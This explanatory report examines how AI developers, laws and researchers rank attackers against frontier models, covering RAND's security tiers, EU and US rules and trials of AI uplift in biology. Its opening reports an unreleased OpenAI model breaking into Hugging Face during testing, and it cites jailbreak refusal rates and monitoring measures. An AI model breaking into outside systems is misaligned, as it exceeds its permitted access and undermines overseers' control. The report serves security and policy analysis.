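On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. Most of the framework dated from December 2023, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had also found early evidence that another model, Astra, might reach the framework's Critical threshold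 for cyberattacks.

By early December the announcement had led to new controls and several public statements, but not to a published replacement for the framework. Whether the controls apply depends mainly on what a model can do. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

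OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached Critical and identified malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself as two dangers. OpenAI sorts users by how much it trusts them and did not divide malicious users into tiers. Accounts that seem riskier get more refusals, and at launch only a small group of testers would have access for advanced security work.

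OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not state how much skill or time an attacker would need to produce the jailbreaks in the tests, so readers can't tell from the figure whether Astra would stop hobbyists or professionals.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, organises safeguards by stage, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

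### One student, several labels

Zhang collected every description of an attacker in twelve developers' frontier safety frameworks, as they stood on 21 April 2026. The survey covered passages on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Eight developers described an attacker in at least one of these areas, while Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI described none. Anthropic described attackers for these weapons but not for cyberattacks.

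Four of the frameworks show how much the descriptions vary:

| Developer | Weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | A moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking |
| Microsoft | A medium-skilled person with a scientific or technical education; an expert with PhD-level education | Low-skilled and low-to-medium-skilled people; a well-resourced expert |
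| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill; well-resourced groups with high skill | No attacker; the measure is work that would take human expert teams a month or more |
| Magic | A malicious non-expert or expert | A person with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power |

OpenAI would class someone with a biology degree and no laboratory career as a novice, Anthropic would class them as having a basic technical background, and Microsoft would probably class them as medium-skilled. If all three companies reported that their models gave no serious help to "low-skilled" people, they could therefore mean different groups of people.

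Magic's 2024 description is the most useful for a test, because an evaluator could recruit a suitable student, supply the computing budget and see what the student achieves in three months. The description also falls between RAND's tiers, because it gives one person with limited experience the time and money of an OC3 operation. Meta's measure for cyberattacks avoids the problem of labelling people, but it doesn't specify who would use the results or what else they would need for an attack.

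Several developers also promise realistic testing. Meta aims to model competent adversaries with suitable incentives, and to account for their money, computing power and access to materials. Microsoft wants evaluators to extrapolate to the resources real attackers would have. Zhang objects that nobody can check such a promise unless the developer first specifies the attacker. For example, a company that promises to test against a "well-resourced" group can choose almost any budget and still claim to have kept its promise.

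The survey did not collect descriptions of people who might steal model weights, so a company with no entry could still have named thieves elsewhere in its policy. It also predates Anthropic's current policy and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Zhang adds that major developers of models with public weights, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely published no descriptions of attackers.

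### European law makes the developer choose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter must define a "security goal" that specifies which attackers its protections should stop. The goal must cover outsiders without state backing, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. It must also reflect the current and expected capabilities of the developer's models.

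The developer must then adopt measures that achieve the goal. The Code lists measures in an appendix, but a developer can substitute others that serve the same purpose. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, set a minimum of RAND's SL3, or an equivalent, for developers' security against well-resourced attackers without state backing. It also mentioned SL4 and SL5 as future levels. The final Code kept the duty to name attackers but dropped the fixed level.

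The final text does not explain the change. One possible reason is that RAND had not intended its lists of measures as a compliance regime.

The final Code gives developers more discretion than the draft did. Its minimum attacker is an outsider without state backing, who could be anyone from OC1 to OC3, whether a teenager with a guessed password or a crime syndicate. The draft would have required a defence against the syndicate. Under the final Code, the regulator has to judge whether the developer has described a capable enough attacker.

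OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of a fuller document that it maintains under the Code. The summary names insiders but no particular outside attackers. The full document may name some, but the public cannot compare the security goal it sets with another company's.

### American laws ask for disclosure

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by internal or external parties. That wording covers both a dishonest contractor and a foreign intelligence service, and the law does not rank them.

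The Act defines catastrophic risk mainly by the harm done in a single incident, which must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. One way a model can contribute is by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition doesn't specify who receives the help, so a developer has to decide whether to test with students or with scientists.

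New York's legislature came closer to naming an attacker in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that called for protection against unauthorised access and misuse, including by "sophisticated actors", but didn't define the phrase. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought the law close to California's, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. Neither state uses RAND's levels or any other scale of attackers.

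Zhang observes that governments have so far mostly enforced transparency and rarely prescribed technical measures. Disclosure can still have some effect on which attackers a company names, because a company that publishes a weak description has to defend it in public. The effect is smaller when the law lets the company publish no description.

### The texts side by side

| Source | Attacker named | Route to harm | Protection required |
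|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 security | Criminals, hacktivists, terrorists, corporate spies, less sophisticated insiders, untargeted state operations | Theft, insiders | Strong protection against the listed groups |
| Anthropic 2026, known weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Misuse, theft | Own plan: ASL-3 or better. Industry: a strong argument that such people gain no significant help |
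| Anthropic 2026, new weapons | Well-resourced teams | Misuse, theft | Own plan: at least ASL-3 strength for more uses. Industry: roughly SL4, and safeguards that such teams cannot reliably jailbreak |
| Anthropic 2026, automated research | Users backed by leading states; insiders up to the chief executive | Misuse, theft, insiders | Own plan: security research, logging and monitoring. Industry: roughly SL4 and strict internal controls |
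| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Novices and experts; others without detail | Misuse | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Novices, experts and small organisations for misuse; insiders for security | Misuse, theft, insiders | Measures that reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level |
| OpenAI, Astra safeguards | "Malicious actors", without tiers | Misuse | Refusals, classifiers, monitoring and restricted access |
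| EU Code of Practice | Outsiders without state backing, insiders, and others the developer expects | Theft, insiders | Measures that achieve the developer's own security goal |
| California | Internal or external parties | Theft, tampering, insiders | A published framework that the developer follows |

None of these texts explicitly requires a developer to stop an intelligence service that has singled it out. Anthropic recommends that level of protection to the industry but does not commit to providing it. The EU Code requires it only if the developer expects such an attacker and includes that attacker in its security goal. A company that considers itself a likely target therefore takes on a heavier duty, which gives companies a reason to understate the threat.

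## How well grounded are the tiers?

RAND's scale rests mainly on the judgement of 32 experts RAND interviewed. They largely agreed about what amateurs, professional hackers and crime syndicates can do, but agreed much less about what states can do. This least certain part of the scale already has practical consequences, because Anthropic uses SL4 as a reference point for the security it recommends.

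### Agreement ends at OC3

The experts' views on defences follow the same pattern. They mostly agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2. At SL3 they argued over details, with some wanting the level slightly stricter or looser and others wanting to add or remove a few measures. At SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about what security can achieve at all. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, including the most capable states, while others thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation.

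If SL3 is enough against everyone, a company that builds SL4 is wasting its money, and if nothing can hinder an OC5 operation, SL5 can't do what its definition requires. A compromise between these views may not describe either one. RAND calls its scores a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, which is a fair summary when opinions cluster but a poor one when they split. If half the experts give an attack a 5 percent chance of success and the other half give it 95 percent, the average of 50 percent would score 3 out of 5, even though none of them believes that estimate.

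The experts' opinions varied little on ordinary hacking but widely on the methods that most distinguish a state from a gang: break-ins, tampering with suppliers, human intelligence, signals that leak from hardware and large stocks of zero-days. Their main point of agreement about attacks specific to AI was that the uncertainty was large.

They also disagreed about measures central to the higher levels. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They were also split on limits on outgoing data, which both SL3 and SL4 rely on. Some thought these limits were extremely useful and barely affected legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive.

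The panel's make-up may have contributed to the uncertainty. Fourteen of the 32 experts worked at leading AI companies and four more used to. Six came from national security agencies and two specialised in insider threats. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the 38 attacks, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. An expert who skipped a score may have agreed with it or known nothing about the attack. The published scores are single numbers, so readers can't see how many experts considered each one or how much they disagreed.

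A second panel had similar disagreements. For their study of AI design know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts around a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The experts again agreed on the two lowest levels. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protection, such as soundproofed or shielded rooms, was worth the cost. Most of those with an intelligence background considered it essential for defending against states. The intelligence experts may know about attacks that remain secret, or they may overrate the methods of their former profession, and outsiders cannot tell which.

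This panel gave yes-or-no ratings, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. A score of 3 could therefore mean that the panel was evenly split on whether an attack was feasible. The study also adopted the five attacker tiers unchanged, so it did not independently test the boundaries between them.

### Most state attacks stay hidden

Records of real attacks can't settle the argument, because most state attacks are missing from the public record. According to RAND, most advanced hacking campaigns go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed also said that the vast majority of top state attacks they knew of had never become public. Anyone who judges attackers only by detected attacks will therefore underestimate the most capable attackers.

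Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks and states carry out 100, and victims discover 60 percent of the criminal attacks but only 5 percent of the state attacks. An analyst would see 600 criminal attacks and five state attacks. States would seem to carry out less than 1 percent of attacks, when their true share is about 9 percent.

The same problem affects figures on how long intruders stay hidden. Zhang cites investigations by the security company Mandiant, which found that intruders in 2025 spent a median of 14 days inside a network before detection. Only about 12 percent stayed longer than six months. Mandiant can measure only the intrusions that somebody found, and ordinary criminals carry out many of those, so its figures do not contradict RAND's claim about campaigns that last for years.

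Analysts know the direction of the error but not its size. RAND checks expert scores against known attacks, which is better at catching experts who underestimate attackers than those who overestimate them. A single documented attack can refute an expert who calls that attack infeasible, but the public record cannot refute one who exaggerates what states can do in secret, because it looks the same whether an attack never happened or was never detected.

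### Price is a poor guide to a state's abilities

Security specialists often judge how hard an attack is by what it costs. In an example from RAND, someone estimates that a way to break into computers through Google's Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A gang that wants it for one theft has to pay the full amount, while a state that uses it in 50 operations spends an average of $10,000 on each. The main drawback of reusing it is the risk that a defender notices and the flaw gets fixed.

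RAND's budget limits leave out what the attacker already owns, which is much of what makes a state dangerous, so two operations with the same budget can differ greatly in strength. A gang with $1 million may have to spend half of it on the Chrome attack, while a state's team with $1 million can take a similar attack from a stockpile. RAND describes this difference only in words, such as "major", "vast" and "state-level" infrastructure.

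### Uneven steps between the tiers

The budget limits rise by a factor of 10, then 100, then 10, then 100. RAND consulted experts when developing the tiers but does not explain how it chose these amounts.

Part of the pattern reflects the size and length of the operations. The table below compares each tier's budget limit with its amount of labour. RAND gives most durations loosely, so in this calculation "several" days, weeks or months means five, and "years" means three.

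| Step | Increase in budget limit | Approximate increase in labour |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 to OC2 | 10 times | 5 times |
| OC2 to OC3 | 100 times | 43 times |
| OC3 to OC4 | 10 times | 24 times |
| OC4 to OC5 | 100 times | 30 times |

On these assumptions, the budget for each week of one person's work is between about $1,000 and $6,400, even though the top budget is a million times the lowest. The budgets and staffing are therefore roughly consistent with each other, but this doesn't explain why a tier should end at ten people working for several months.

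National budgets are another rough check. RAND cites an American defence budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and an estimate of $400 million to $800 million for North Korea. A hundred OC4 operations at the full $10 million each would cost $1 billion, which is within the American budget but above the North Korean estimate. This fits the claim that only the top states can run so many in a year, but it doesn't show that OC4 should end at $10 million instead of $5 million or $30 million.

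The tiers are so wide that a company expecting a $15 million operation has to choose between SL4, meant for operations of up to $10 million, and SL5, meant for operations with almost 70 times the budget it expects. RAND asked experts only about the five tiers as it had defined them. A better test of the tiers' limits would ask experts to score operations of many sizes, such as $3 million, $10 million and $30 million, to see whether attackers' abilities jump at a certain point.

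### Two attackers without a clear order

A more basic problem, which better data on the limits would not solve, is that some attackers have no clear ranking. One attacker is clearly stronger than another if it is at least as strong in every respect and stronger in at least one, but this rule doesn't rank two attackers that are each stronger in a different respect.

Take a skilled hacker who works alone for two years with $5,000, and a gang of eight who work for three months with $600,000. The gang fits OC3. The hacker is harder to place, and the result depends on the method:

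- **By people and money**, the hacker belongs in OC2, below the gang.
- **By time**, the hacker belongs in OC5, above the gang, because even OC4 operations last only a year.
- **By total labour**, the two are equal, since each puts in 24 months of work.

The difference affects which defences will work. A company that fixes known software flaws quickly might stop a gang that needs a result within three months, but could still be vulnerable to a hacker who spends a year studying a program the company wrote itself.

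RAND accepts this simplification and advises readers to find the tier that best fits the operation they have in mind, then adapt their security where the operation differs. This works well when the attributes rise together. A leading intelligence service has money, staff, skill and time, while a bored teenager usually lacks at least money and staff. A single scale is least reliable for uneven attackers, such as a lone expert or a rich group of beginners. AI may make such attackers more common by giving skills to people who lack them.

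### Adding up points for an attack

Product testers often account for attackers with uneven resources and expertise by adding up points. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, an evaluator scores what an attack requires and calls the total its attack potential. A higher total means a harder attack, so a product is better protected if the easiest attack that works against it scores highly.

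*Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) gives the range of points for the general method and for a version for smartcards, such as bank cards. The smartcard version scores the work of finding an attack separately from the work of carrying it out.

| Factor | General method | Smartcards: finding the attack | Smartcards: carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 (under a week) to 19 (over six months) | 1 (under a day) to 6 (over four months) | 3 (under a day) to 10 (over four months) |
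| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (several experts) | 0 to 7 | 0 to 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (critical secrets) | 0 to 9 | 0 to 5 |
| Opportunity to attack | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | Not scored | Not scored |
| Number of cards needed | Not scored | 0 (under 10) to 3 (100 or more) | 0 to 6 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built items) | 1 to 7 | 2 to 8 |

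The smartcard version can also add points for removing a chip's packaging and for using test cards whose secrets the attacker already knows.

Suppose several experts need more than four months and several custom-built machines to find a way into a card, but use only public information and fewer than ten cards. Finding the attack scores 6 for time, 7 for expertise and 7 for equipment, a total of 20. The experts then publish a tool that lets a layman repeat the attack in under a day with standard equipment. Carrying it out scores 3 for time and 2 for equipment, bringing the total to 25. If this is the easiest attack on the card, the card is rated resistant to attackers of "moderate" potential, the second-highest of four ratings. The highest requires 31 points.

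The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) adds the two parts because a complete attack needs both. But once the tool is public, the next attacker only has to carry out the attack, which accounts for 5 points. A rating based on all 25 points therefore reflects the difficulty the experts faced better than the danger from people who download their tool.

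Adding points always produces an order, but the order depends on how many points each factor is worth. Under the general method, an attack that takes a layman more than six months scores 19, while one that takes several experts less than a week scores 9. The layman's attack therefore rates as more than twice as demanding, but a different set of points could reverse the order.

*Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, draws on experience from earlier evaluations. Laboratories attack many similar products and can compare the points assigned to each attack with the work it took. RAND had no comparable series of tests for the theft of model weights.

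Experience with one product may not carry over to another. O'Donoghue, who chairs a group of attack specialists at the industry body GlobalPlatform, complains that people apply the smartcard method beyond its intended uses because few accepted alternatives exist. The method concentrates on physical attacks, while owners of connected devices worry more about remote ones. It also largely ignores attacks that combine several flaws. Policymakers could similarly extend RAND's scale from the theft of weights to other dangers, because they have few other rankings to choose from.

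### Rankings for factories, armies and power plants

IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, has four security levels. The lowest protects against casual or accidental misuse. The other three protect against deliberate attackers with increasing resources, skill and motivation, which the standards describe in words such as "low", "moderate" and "high" instead of dollars. The levels are based on consensus among specialists. An operator can choose different levels for different kinds of protection, such as a high one for access control and a lower one for availability. The levels share the names SL1 to SL4 with RAND's, so a factory and an AI company can both claim "SL4" and mean different things.

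The US Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) sorts attackers into six tiers by what they can do with software and hardware flaws. The lowest two tiers use known flaws, the middle two find new ones, and the top two create them, for instance by tampering with a product before the customer receives it. The boundaries between these pairs mark changes in what an attacker does, so they are easier to justify than a limit of $10 million. They still rest on the judgement of the board, an independent adviser to the Secretary of Defense, whose task force finished collecting information in August 2012.

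Attackers can also borrow abilities from a higher tier. CTOvision's *Consider This Defense Science Board Warning in Light of the OPM Hack* notes that well-resourced adversaries could offer their capabilities to weaker ones. A criminal gang with a state's tools would be much more dangerous than one would expect from its budget.

Nuclear regulators describe a particular set of attackers that a site has to be able to stop, called the design basis threat, rather than ranking attackers in tiers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version includes well-trained attackers who are willing to die and who may have explosives, vehicles and help from an insider. The commission keeps details such as the number of attackers secret. It bases the threat on intelligence and past attacks, and it tests plants with mock assaults.

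American rules do not require a nuclear plant to defend itself against an enemy state, and the government takes responsibility for that danger. But AI policies rarely specify who should deal with an attacker too strong for the company to stop.

Even regulators with access to intelligence can let the cost of defense influence which threats they plan for. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office reviewed how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had revised its design basis threat, the description of the attack that plants must be able to defend against. Commission staff had removed some weapons from a draft after the industry objected. The auditors warned that the commission seemed to have considered what plants could reasonably defend against, and not only what terrorists might do. AI companies that write their own descriptions of attackers have the same incentive to leave out threats that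 are hard to defend against, and they face less outside scrutiny.

### Six attributes instead of one scale

Zhang, in a master's project, proposes that evaluators keep an attacker's attributes separate. His taxonomy has six, each with its own tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Main basis for the tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Writes prompts in existing products | Achieves what the field thought impossible | A standard vocabulary for reporting cyber threats, checked against AI courses |
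| Prior knowledge of the field | None | Intuitive mastery | Theories of how people acquire skills |
| Organisation | One person or a tiny cell | An institution of 100 or more people | A model applied to 254 cases from a terrorism database |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large permanent facilities | Differences in access, control and scale |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Costs of past plots and crimes |
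| Time | Under a day | Over six months | Terrorists' planning times and hackers' time inside networks |

Infrastructure has four tiers and the other attributes have five each, which allows 12,500 different profiles. Zhang works through two of them. One is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, access to a university laboratory, several months and less than $1,000. The other is a criminal gang of five with rented infrastructure, a moderate budget and more skill with AI than the researcher, but less specialist knowledge and at most a week.

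Zhang doesn't add up the tier numbers, but doing so would give the researcher 13 and the gang 15. If knowledge and time counted double, the researcher would lead by 20 to 19, so which attacker ranks higher depends on how the attributes are weighted.

Keeping the attributes separate leads to better tests. The researcher already knows the biology, so Zhang suggests recruiting experts and testing whether the model helps them plan. For the gang, he suggests testing whether the model supplies missing knowledge about targets and methods over several sessions. An evaluator who called both attackers "moderately capable" might run the same test for both and learn little about either.

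The evidence behind the tiers is uneven. For money, Zhang relies heavily on a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The evidence for larger sums comes from a few cases, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost about $900,000 in 2026 prices, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which cost about $69 million. Zhang calls the top tier a preliminary attempt.

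Only 272 of the 1,360 terrorism cases in Zhang's source had usable information on planning time. A quarter of those plots took up to 20 days to plan, half up to 95 days and three-quarters up to 285 days. His time tiers instead end at a day, a week, a month and six months, partly because AI may shorten preparations. The hacking data measure the time between a break-in and its discovery rather than planning time, and Zhang treats both sources only as rough proxies.

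His results don't independently support RAND's limits, because he used RAND's definitions to help choose his attributes and three of his four boundaries for money match RAND's. He also judged the quality of the taxonomy himself and reports no test of whether two evaluators would give the same attacker the same profile.

The taxonomy is more useful for designing tests than for setting levels of protection. Regulators can't write 12,500 standards, and if they require more security against stronger attackers, they need a way to decide which attackers are stronger. Zhang describes the attackers more clearly, but regulators still have to choose which ones a company should stop.

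### Lapsus$ and the limits of a low tier

Low-tier attackers sometimes breach companies with very large security budgets. In 2021 and 2022 a loose group called Lapsus$, some of whose members were teenagers, broke into Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung and other large firms. The group stole some of Microsoft's source code through what Microsoft described as limited access. RAND lists Microsoft among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

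The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board examined the group in 2023 and found that it had relied mainly on cheap, well-known techniques. Its members took over people's phone numbers to intercept login codes, tricked help desks, and paid employees or contractors for access, none of which required a zero-day exploit or a state's resources.

The second panel's ratings help explain such cases. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought several attacks were feasible even for OC1, including tricking staff, using exposed passwords and exploiting badly configured systems. These attacks succeed mainly because defenders make mistakes. A company's size offers little protection, since a larger company has more employees who might make one.

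Lapsus$ is also hard to place on the scale. It had more than one member, which points to OC3, but its methods and apparent resources were closer to OC2. In either case, its success is evidence against assuming that low-tier attackers are harmless, but it doesn't contradict RAND, whose scores already allow for amateurs who trick staff.

The Lapsus$ case is limited evidence about the theft of weights. Many Microsoft engineers need to use source code, whereas a careful AI company would let far fewer people copy its weights. The public also knows a lot about Lapsus$ because the group boasted about its break-ins online, while intelligence services try to keep theirs secret. Famous cases therefore make reckless amateurs look more important relative to states than they are.

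### A shared vocabulary

RAND anticipated some of these objections. Its tiers mark thresholds on a continuum, so the ranking doesn't depend on attackers falling into five natural groups. RAND offers the tiers as a common vocabulary and defines them explicitly enough for readers to notice where their own concerns differ.

That is a good answer to the complaint that the cut-offs are arbitrary. Meteorologists sort hurricanes into five categories by wind speed, and the categories help people prepare even though storms don't change suddenly at the boundaries. Similarly, a company and a regulator discussing OC3 can both picture an operation of roughly the same size, which they could not do with a phrase like "sophisticated attackers".

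The case for the tiers is weaker once a policy turns them into requirements, because the position of a boundary then determines what a company has to build. Nobody outside a foreign intelligence service can measure the operation it is planning. A policy that relies on a tier would be easier to check if it also described the kind of operation the tier represents, including its people, money, time, tools and existing access. At OC4 and OC5, the policy should also give reasons to expect the required defences to work, since the experts who helped build the scale could not agree that they would.

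## Do the tiers fit misuse through a model's normal interface?

The highest-ranked attackers matter most for model theft because they are the hardest to keep out. For misuse through a chat window or an API, lower-ranked attackers can matter more. A state weapons programme may gain less from a model than a beginner would, and there are far more beginners than states.

### An example with invented numbers

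Suppose three kinds of attacker are trying to make a biological weapon. The figures below are invented, and the last three columns come from multiplying the number of attackers by their chance of success.

| Attacker | Number trying | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Expected successes without | Expected successes with | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
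| Trained small team | 50 | 2% | 5% | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| State programme | 5 | 80% | 82% | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.1 |

Even when both have the model, a state programme is 820 times as likely to succeed as a novice. But the model adds 1.8 expected successes among novices and only 0.1 among state programmes, so a developer has more reason to keep the model from helping novices than from helping state programmes.

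Small changes in the assumptions can alter this result. If the model made novices three times as likely to succeed instead of ten times, it would add only 0.4 successes among them, and the small teams would become the main concern. The same would happen if half as many novices tried. Nobody knows how many people would try, but researchers can measure part of the uplift.

The example also counts every weapon equally, although a state could probably build a more destructive one. States and lone attackers also call for different defences. According to a policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, while governments mostly have to deter a state programme. Filters on a model cut off information, so they are better suited to stopping a lone attacker than a state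 programme.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial in which novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with internet search. (This is not the Zhang who wrote the taxonomy of attackers.) The researchers recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had no scientific background and answered written questions, using language models for one task and only internet search for the next. The other 47 had a technical background and could program. Most of them did one longer task, with or without the models. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

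Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The researchers report a ratio of odds of 4.16, where odds are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

On a test of practical virology, novices scored 5 percent with internet search and 28 percent with the models, while experts without AI scored 22 percent. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. This doesn't make them equal to experts in general. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and nobody tested them with the same models.

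The models often did better alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49 percent without a human, while novices using them scored 25 percent. Many novices therefore did not get the best help available, and people who learn to use the models better could gain more.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar effect for planning. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with leading models as for those with only the internet.

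### Novices in a laboratory

A good written plan is of limited use to someone who can't carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested practical work with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. The researchers gave all of them internet access and also gave a randomly chosen half the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

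The five tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

Other results were more favourable to the models. In growing cells, 69 percent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. More people in the group with models reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. But both groups rated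 YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial was small enough that it could easily have missed a modest benefit from the models it tested, though a very large one seems unlikely. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 19 percent of people without models and 40 percent of people with them would complete the core tasks. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

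If novices in the invented example became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, rather than ten times, the model would add only 0.08 successes among them, slightly fewer than among states. But the 1.4 estimate is for a single task, and an attack involves many. If a model raised the chance of success that much at each of five independent steps, the chance of completing all five would be more than five times as high. There was little sign of such compounding in the trial, where the pooled estimate for completing all three core tasks was only 1.3.

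### Poor hands or poor advice?

The novices' lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people gain in the lab, could explain the weak result. So could bad advice from the models. The difference matters because developers can improve the advice much faster than novices can gain years of practice.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report a reanalysis of the trial by researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The reanalysis covered one task, choosing pieces of DNA and then joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right pieces. But many had requested several pieces, and their notebooks showed that they often used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt.

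Twelve people completed the task, which is 21 percent of the 56 who seemed to have chosen correctly but 41 percent of the 29 who had a workable approach. Hands-on work was therefore probably a smaller obstacle than it first appeared, although the people who chose badly might have failed at it too. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so a new trial could find more uplift.

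SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that society relies too much on inexperience as a defence. The trial offers some support for this, since more than half of the participants without models learned to grow cells in eight weeks, but very few in either group completed the whole core sequence.

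A large improvement in laboratory work might not raise the overall danger proportionately. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by humans.

### Which attackers the trials represent

The participants in these studies resemble only some of the people a developer might worry about.

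| Trial | Attacker it resembles | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A patient beginner with a computer and access to several models | Laboratory work; experts who use models |
| AISI | A beginner who wants a written plan | Carrying out the plan |
| Hong and colleagues | A beginner with eight weeks, an equipped laboratory and models without safety classifiers | Obtaining equipment and materials; getting past classifiers; experts and organised teams |

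Hong and colleagues' participants are hard to place in a single tier. They had the laboratory skills of an amateur, but RAND's $1,000 budget for amateurs (OC1) would not pay for a laboratory like theirs. Most were undergraduates and half studied biological subjects, so they were also better prepared than many members of the public.

None of the three trials measured how much models help experts. OpenAI tried to in 2024 by giving written tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With GPT-4, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and the model is now very old. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the least skilled people always gain the most.

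An expert can recognise bad advice of the kind that misled novices in the laboratory, and knows what to ask next. But an expert who already has every necessary skill gains little from a model. Uplift may therefore be greatest among people in the middle, who can check a model's answers but lack a particular skill or colleague. In the invented example, the trained small team fits this description best.

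Trials with experts are harder to design, because two experts can differ far more than two beginners. Researchers could give each expert some tasks with a model and some without, then compare that person's results, as Zhang and colleagues did with ten of their novices.

### Breaking a safeguard and building a weapon take different skills

To benefit from a model's dangerous knowledge, a misuser first has to get past its safeguards. Someone can be good at jailbreaking without knowing any biology, or the reverse. RAND ranks attackers by their skill in hacking and related professions, while company policies mostly rank them by scientific training, so neither ranking covers both skills.

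The trials treated safeguards differently. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, so they measured what novices could do with a model's help once they had it. Zhang and colleagues included people experienced in testing language models, and 89.6 percent of those who used models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. That figure is weak evidence of how safeguards would handle requests for an actual weapon, because the participants were answering test questions, some of which the safeguards may not have been designed to block.

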